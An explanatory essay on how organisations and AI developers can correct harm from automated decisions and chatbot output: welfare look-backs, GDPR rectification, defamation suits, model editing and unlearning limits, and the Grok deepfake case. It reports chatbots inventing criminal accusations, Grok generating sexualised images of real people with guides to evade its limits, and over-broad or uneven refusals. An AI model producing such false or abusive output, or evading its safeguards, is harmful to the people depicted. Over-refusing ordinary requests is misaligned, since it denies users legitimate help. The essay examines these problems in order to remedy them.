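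A clear rule also saved time. The OPTN's ban on the race-based formulas took effect in July 2022, and programmes had to confirm by 3 January 2024 that they had checked their lists, submitted the corrections and notified candidates. The Dutch, who had no such rule, had received 31,325 applications and completed 1,607 assessments by April 2021, and took until the end of 2025 to complete the rest.

Admitting fault helped less than one might expect. The Dutch cabinet promised the €30,000 in December 2020 and resigned over the scandal the next month, but it still had to decide who counted as a victim. Michigan fought the lawsuit for seven years, until its Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the falsely accused could seek money from the state. Australia's Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, called the scheme "illegal and immoral" in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, but she was describing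 a policy of the opposing party's government. The OPTN paid nobody, which presumably made its mistake easier to correct.

These cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor mattered, but they suggest that a lender should reverse refusals before arguing about losses.

### Should everyone affected be paid?

The case for automatic blanket correction is that the organisation made the mistake, has the records and can act without waiting for people who are ill, frightened or unaware. Individual claims shift the burden to the people affected. Dutch parents who want an individual calculation of their losses have to show that the benefits affair plausibly caused them, and they may end up with less than the standard amount.

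The objection to blanket correction is that it also benefits people whom the original decision treated correctly. If Michigan had cancelled every fraud finding, it would have cleared the people accused in the 15 per cent of findings, about 9,400, that its own review upheld. That would have been acceptable in exchange for immediate relief, because the state could have accused those people again after a human had looked at the evidence. Reopening a case that was closed too generously is much easier than recovering money that has been paid out and spent.

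Large payments make the objection stronger. In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. If so, they received at least €600 million, because the minimum payment was €30,000 each. The dispute concerns parents whose benefit the tax office stopped because they had supposedly not answered its letters. Newly found records of those letters could undermine some of these parents' claims.

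Palmen rejects NRC's account as incorrect and incomplete. She argues that the records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied, and that many parents had several grounds for recognition. Both points are fair, but only reassessing everyone would settle the question. She refuses to do that because it would cause great unrest and delay, so NRC's figure remains neither confirmed nor refuted. A document on the website of the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch Senate, shows that when asked in parliament how often the compensation exceeded the actual harm, the government gave the sums it had paid but no estimate of the harm.

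The Dutch scheme combined a high fixed payment with a slow individual test of who should get it. A better design would correct the decisions for everyone in a clearly defined group, add a modest fixed sum, and individually assess only people with large losses. Robodebt's new settlement is closer to this, but only people who registered can use it.

In the lending example, the objection is strongest against paying all 2,400, since 71 per cent of them would have defaulted. It is weaker against paying the 550. Of these, 250 would have defaulted too, but the lender now accepts that applicants with their scores should get a loan, and it can't tell which 250 they are.

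### What a look-back cannot repair

When old records are missing, the rules of the review determine who is disadvantaged. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 Black patients at one American transplant centre were eligible for extra waiting time, but 104 lacked the laboratory results needed to prove it. Only 109 received a correction. The Dutch authorities could instead count a missing record of their letters in the parent's favour. That is fairer to victims, because the organisation was responsible for keeping the records, but it also led to the dispute over the 20,000.

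EU data protection law can make past decisions harder to reopen, because it forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it. A lender that promptly deletes refused applications protects the applicants' privacy but can't later find the ones it wronged. It could keep a restricted copy for a fixed period and, after that, accept applicants' own documents instead.

Anyone can still recalculate Robodebt's averages or the kidney formula by hand. But if a lender no longer has the old version of its credit model, it can't reproduce the old scores. It can only run old applications through the corrected model to see who would now be approved. It can't show what the old version got wrong, which matters if it wants the developer to share the cost.

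Some losses have no remedy. Nine of the 274 patients had died by the time of the study, and extra waiting time doesn't give back the years patients spent on dialysis. One Dutch mother received €197,092 and said it all went on debts and that she had lost her home twice. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to her three children too, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The children had already received fixed payments of €6,000 to €8,000, which the court regarded as support, not damages. It called the family's case exceptional, so other children can't rely on the same result.

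A refused applicant who paid €40 more in interest elsewhere is unlikely to spend an evening filling in forms to recover it. The Dutch government no longer presumes that parents suffered additional damage if they repaid less than €2,000 a year for one or two years. This saves money for more serious cases, but it means that parents with smaller losses must provide extra evidence, even though they have the least reason to collect it.

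Public bodies paid the compensation in all three welfare cases. A private lender that bought its model may want to delay compensation until it can agree with the developer on who is responsible, and their contract may cap what the developer owes. The lender made the decisions and knows which applicants it refused, so it should pay them first and then try to recover the developer's share.

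## Contesting generated text and images

A lender can reopen a loan refusal because it has a record of the decision. When a chatbot generates a false statement about someone, there may be no decision to reopen, and the only record may be a conversation in a stranger's account.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer was that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence (Fortune, 2025). None of this had happened. The answer did include his correct home town and the correct number and gender of his children, and it is still unclear where those details came from (The Decoder).

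### Why there is often nothing to reverse

Holmen found the statement because he was the user, but the person described is often someone else, who can't contest a statement without knowing about it. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, learned what Google's AI was generating about it only when its sales staff asked former customers why they had cancelled. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the customers had read that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed.

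A chatbot's answers also vary because it usually picks its words partly at random, whereas a lender's model normally gives the same file the same score every time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. Suppose a chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal in 5 per cent of its answers about her. If 10,000 people ask about her, about 500 will read the accusation, but if she asks 20 times herself, she has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it. After a repair, she would need about 300 answers in a row without the accusation to be reasonably sure that the rate had fallen below 1 per cent.

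Finally, a language model may have no entry to correct, unlike a credit file, which has a line for each debt. The model has billions of numbers, called weights, which together determine how likely each next word is, and a false sentence may come from a combination of true ones. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a court reporter whom a chatbot described as a criminal because it mixed him up with the cases he had covered. His articles were accurate, so deleting an error from the training data would not have helped. The law firm Benesch notes that false accusations of this kind often have no traceable source or cite invented ones.

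### What users and deployers can do

A user can regenerate an answer, edit it before passing it on, or report it. Regenerating or editing protects only the people who would have read that copy. Reporting is more useful to the person the answer describes, especially if the user includes the exact question, the date, the model's name and whether web search was on. Saving the conversation also helps, since a later attempt may not reproduce the answer.

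The deployer here is the company that offers the model to the public, for example in a search engine or on a social network. It can filter certain requests or switch a feature off, usually without the developer's help if the two are separate. In November 2025 Google removed its Gemma model from a public testing site after an American senator complained that it had generated a false accusation of rape against her. The removal was quick, but Google could not switch off the copies of Gemma that people had downloaded.

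### Correction and erasure under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR is little help to Holmen, because no organisation made a decision about him. He can rely on Article 5(1)(d), which requires personal data to be accurate and companies to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. Article 16 gives him a right to rectification, and Article 17 a right to erasure in certain circumstances. People have these rights even if they have never used the service.

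noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, has used the accuracy rule against OpenAI twice. It complained to the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024 that ChatGPT gave a wrong birthday for its founder, according to IAPP's *Alleged AI chatbot hallucination becomes basis of GDPR complaint* (2024). OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, as heise online reports. In March 2025 noyb (2025) filed a complaint with the Norwegian authority on Holmen's behalf. It wanted the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and to fine the company. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision so far.

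ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI let it search the web. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* describes asking the same question and getting neutral details about people with similar names. noyb maintains that the false information remains in the system (Dawn (2025)). The improved answer doesn't show whether this is true. A fairer test would be to ask the original model the same question many times with web search turned off.

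The dispute determines what OpenAI must do for him. Blocking the answer may be enough if only the output counts as personal data, but if the model contains inaccurate personal data, blocking leaves that data in place. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded later that year that whether they do has to be judged model by model.

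A developer can also argue that a chatbot's purpose is to produce plausible text, so users should not expect every answer to be accurate. This is reasonable when someone asks for a short story, but much less reasonable when they ask who a named person is. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT concluded in May 2024 that warning users about mistakes is useful but does not satisfy the accuracy rule, and that technical impossibility is no excuse. These conclusions strongly support Holmen, but they leave open which technical fix would be good enough. Blocking his name would stop the accusation, but wouldn't provide the correct information that rectification is supposed to provide.

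### Does the Council's October text limit rectification?

On 21 October 2026 the Council of the European Union approved its version of the GDPR amendments. The Paypers (2026), citing noyb, reports that a new Article 88bis would presume that companies have an overriding "legitimate interest" in processing personal data to train or use AI. The Council also wants to narrow the definition of personal data so that it would often exclude pseudonyms such as user IDs.

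Nothing in that account limits the right to rectification for AI systems. A statement about a named person would still be personal data, and a lawful reason to process data does not make the data accurate. The right to erasure is more at risk, because one ground for demanding erasure is that the processing was unlawful, and that would be harder to argue if the law presumed the processing was lawful. A person could still object under Article 21, which the Council's text mentions.

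Two other parts of the reform could matter to people in Holmen's position. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 covered sensitive data, such as health data, that remain in a model by accident. If removing the data took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead keep them out of the model's outputs. If that clause survives, EU law would accept suppression instead of removal for some of the most harmful information. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) observed in June that much of what remained of the reform had moved into recitals (non-binding explanatory passages) and EDPB guidance. The details could therefore change without an amendment to Article 16. The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position.

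### Defamation suits in the United States

Americans have no general right to rectification, so they have mostly sued for defamation. The plaintiff usually has to prove that the defendant was at fault in communicating a false and damaging statement of fact to someone else.

OpenAI won the first known case to reach a decision. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and after several failed attempts it stated that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group (Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*). A Georgia court dismissed Walters' claim in May 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the court relied on OpenAI's warnings about inaccurate output and on Riehl's admission that he had not believed the statement. It also noted that Walters had not asked OpenAI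 for a correction before suing, which ruled out punitive damages under Georgia law. Anyone considering a lawsuit should therefore request a correction in writing first.

Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that lawsuits of this kind have no future if such warnings are enough to defeat liability. But he also thinks Walters' case was too weak to settle much. The only reader recognised the statement as false, so it is hard to see how it damaged Walters' reputation.

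Wolf River has better evidence, because its customers believed what they read and cancelled. It sued Google in March 2025 and wants more than $100 million. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026. The case will test how much a warning protects a company like Google when readers lose faith in a business anyway. The exact output also matters, because the customers had read about a settlement, whereas the answer quoted in the complaint described a lawsuit still in progress (Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*).

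Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over false output linking him to the 2021 Capitol riot. He dropped the case in August after the two agreed to work together on reducing political bias and false content. He then sued Google for more than $15 million over output that falsely accused him of sexual assault. As of November 2025, no plaintiff in these cases had won in court, according to The Daily Record (2025). The agreement with Meta could help other people if it improves the model. Damages would compensate only the plaintiff, unless the cost persuaded the developer to change the output.

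### Which repairs remove the content

Developers have several ways to stop a false statement, and most of them leave the model able to produce it.

| Option | How it works | Does it remove the content? |
|---|---|---|
| Block a name or request | A filter stops the question or the answer | No, it suppresses it |
| Ground answers in sources | The system looks up documents and summarises them | No, the model stays the same |
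| Fine-tune | The developer trains the model further on correct answers or refusals | Usually not; another wording may bring it back |
| Edit the model | The developer alters selected weights to replace one fact | It aims to replace it, with mixed results |
| Unlearn | The developer trains the model to stop producing certain material | It aims to, but often only suppresses it |
| Retrain without the data | The developer builds the model again | It removes the data, but the model can still invent things |

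Grounding is attractive because it can replace a false claim with a true one, as it seems to have done for Holmen. But Google's answer about Wolf River also cited sources, and the complaint alleges that those sources did not support the answer. The developer therefore has to check that the summary matches the documents.

Model editing looks more precise, but it worked far less often on ordinary question-answering tasks than earlier studies had reported. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a success rate of 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in the earlier studies. One reason was that the earlier tests fed the model the correct words as it wrote its answer, so one wrong word could not lead to others. Performance also collapsed after 1,000 edits in a row, so a developer with thousands of complaints could not simply make one edit for each.

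Unlearning has a similar problem. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities. The treated models still had 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. This rose to 83 per cent after quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of it. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.41 to 0.43, both values round to 0.4. Companies routinely quantise models, so a repair that passes a laboratory test may fail in the version people use.

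Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tried to recover facts that unlearning was meant to remove. They retrained the models on some of the facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from those. This restored 88 per cent of the original accuracy, so most of the information was still in the models. The method requires retraining the model, so it is open to someone who has downloaded the model but not to someone who can only type questions into a chatbot.

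Better methods exist, but they need a lot of computing power. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a partly scrambled copy of a model to imitate one that had undergone unlearning. The copy learns from the outputs, which no longer contain the unwanted material. On artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted attempts to recover that material as well as a model trained from scratch without it did, and took 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power. No developer will use that much computing power for one complaint, but it could address many complaints together in the next model it trains anyway.

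All these experiments concern material the model had learned. An invented murder may never have been in the training data, so there may be nothing specific to forget. Unlearning the true facts about Holmen could make matters worse, because the model would have less to go on when asked about him. Kalai and colleagues argue that models invent answers partly because common tests reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. Training a model to say when it doesn't know would help people who have never complained, and is probably the best long-term fix for false statements about little-known people.

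### The limits on Grok's image generation

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from the affiliated company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) reports that they used ordinary photos posted online. AI Forensics, a research organisation, examined material from the last week of December and found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81 per cent of those people presented as women, according to Computer Weekly.

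*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated from a sample. Even a much lower number would be too many for the children's families to report one at a time.

The British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into deepfakes on X on 12 January 2026. Two days later xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users (Muvija M (2026), in *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*). Several other governments had also objected, so the change can't be attributed to the investigation alone, but xAI made it before any regulator had reached a finding.

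The repair was incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still sexualised images of people even when told that those people did not consent, and X later disclosed further restrictions, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, while guides to getting round the limits circulated openly (Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026)). Some of these images may have predated the restrictions, since stopping new images does not delete old ones. To have old images deleted, the people depicted need a right to removal. Since May 2026, the American Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, including generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

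Regulators have found little, given the scale of the problem. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, reports one fault. In certain circumstances, accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. X fixed the fault immediately, but the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has since narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and has not issued even a provisional finding of a breach.

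Ofcom also can't investigate xAI over illegal images made in the standalone Grok app, because Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of generation (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). The data protection regulator can investigate both X and xAI, and it opened a case in February (The Independent's *Data regulator investigating X over sexual images created by Grok chatbot*).

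The European Commission's investigation of X under the Digital Services Act was still open in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, it could stop platforms from leaving integrated chatbots out of their reports, which would help expose future faults before thousands of people have to complain.

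### The EU ban from 2 December 2026

The EU has since amended the AI Act to ban companies from marketing AI systems that are intended to create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or that lack reasonable safety measures to prevent this. The amendment also bans using a system to make such content (Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026)). People can complain to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, or go to court, and companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

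*EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ban covers realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable adult's intimate parts, or that adult in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It may therefore not cover edits that put a woman in a bikini, which is roughly what many of the Grok images were. It is also uncertain which safety measures count as reasonable. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

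Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it has not enforced the ones it has. The delay in the Grok case supports her doubt, but the Digital Services Act concerns what platforms host and spread. The new ban applies to the generator itself, even one with no social network attached, so it fills a gap if the authorities enforce it.

### What suppression costs other people

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier generated a false story that he had been imprisoned for bribery, when he had in fact helped to expose the bribery. The block kept ChatGPT from repeating the false story, but also from giving the true one or naming anyone else called Brian Hood.

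The name David Mayer, which many people share, was also blocked. OpenAI removed the block and said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. While such a block is in place, anyone could hide the name in a document to stop the chatbot from summarising it.

A narrower filter might block only sentences that connect a name with a crime. Users could still look up a mayor's career, but the filter would have to distinguish a false accusation from an accurate report about someone with the same name. Politicians could also request such blocks to hide true reports. A developer should therefore require evidence that the statement is false, and block a name only temporarily while it works on grounding or retraining the model.

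Broad filters can also affect some groups more than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined a list of forbidden words that developers had used to clean a large collection of training text. The list removed 42 per cent of documents probably written in African American English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those in white American English. A filter on a model's answers, rather than its training data, could have the same effect if it relied on similar words.

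Refusals can also depend on who is asking. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, gave a chatbot invented user biographies and found that it refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user was supposedly younger, female or Asian American. Harmless requests could be refused unevenly in the same way. An image filter that rejects every photo with exposed skin would stop abuse but also turn away a breast-cancer charity. The charity can use the refused request to show that it was harmless, but few systems offer anyone to appeal to, so the developer should test the filter on ordinary requests from different groups before releasing it.
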